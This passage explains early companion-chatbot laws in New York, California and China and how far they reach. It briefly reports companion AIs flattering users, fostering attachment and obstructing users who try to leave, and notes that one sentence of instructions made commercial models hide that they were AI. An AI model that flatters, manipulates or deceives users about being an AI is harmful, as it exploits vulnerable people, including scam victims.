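The first laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with suicide, children and people who mistake a machine for a human. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, also requires such a procedure, and companies must disclose that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. For users they know are minors, companies must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit content and give regular reminders to take a break.

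These reminders would do little about attachment or flattery. Participants in the four-week study knew they were talking to an AI and still became attached to it, and flattery worked equally well regardless of who or what people thought it came from. Disclosure would matter more in a romance scam, because the victim has to believe the admirer is human. But criminals will not comply with disclosure rules, and Gressel and colleagues needed only one sentence of instructions to stop commercial models from revealing that they were AI.

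An earlier version of California's bill would have restricted the use of unpredictable rewards to keep users engaged, but legislators removed that part. China's internet regulator went further in draft rules published in December 2025. The rules would directly address the goodbye tactics by requiring emotional companions to offer an easy way to exit and forbidding them from obstructing users who want to leave. Neither American law limits what a companion may ask an adult to buy, install or sign, although ordinary fraud law would still apply if the request relied on a lie.
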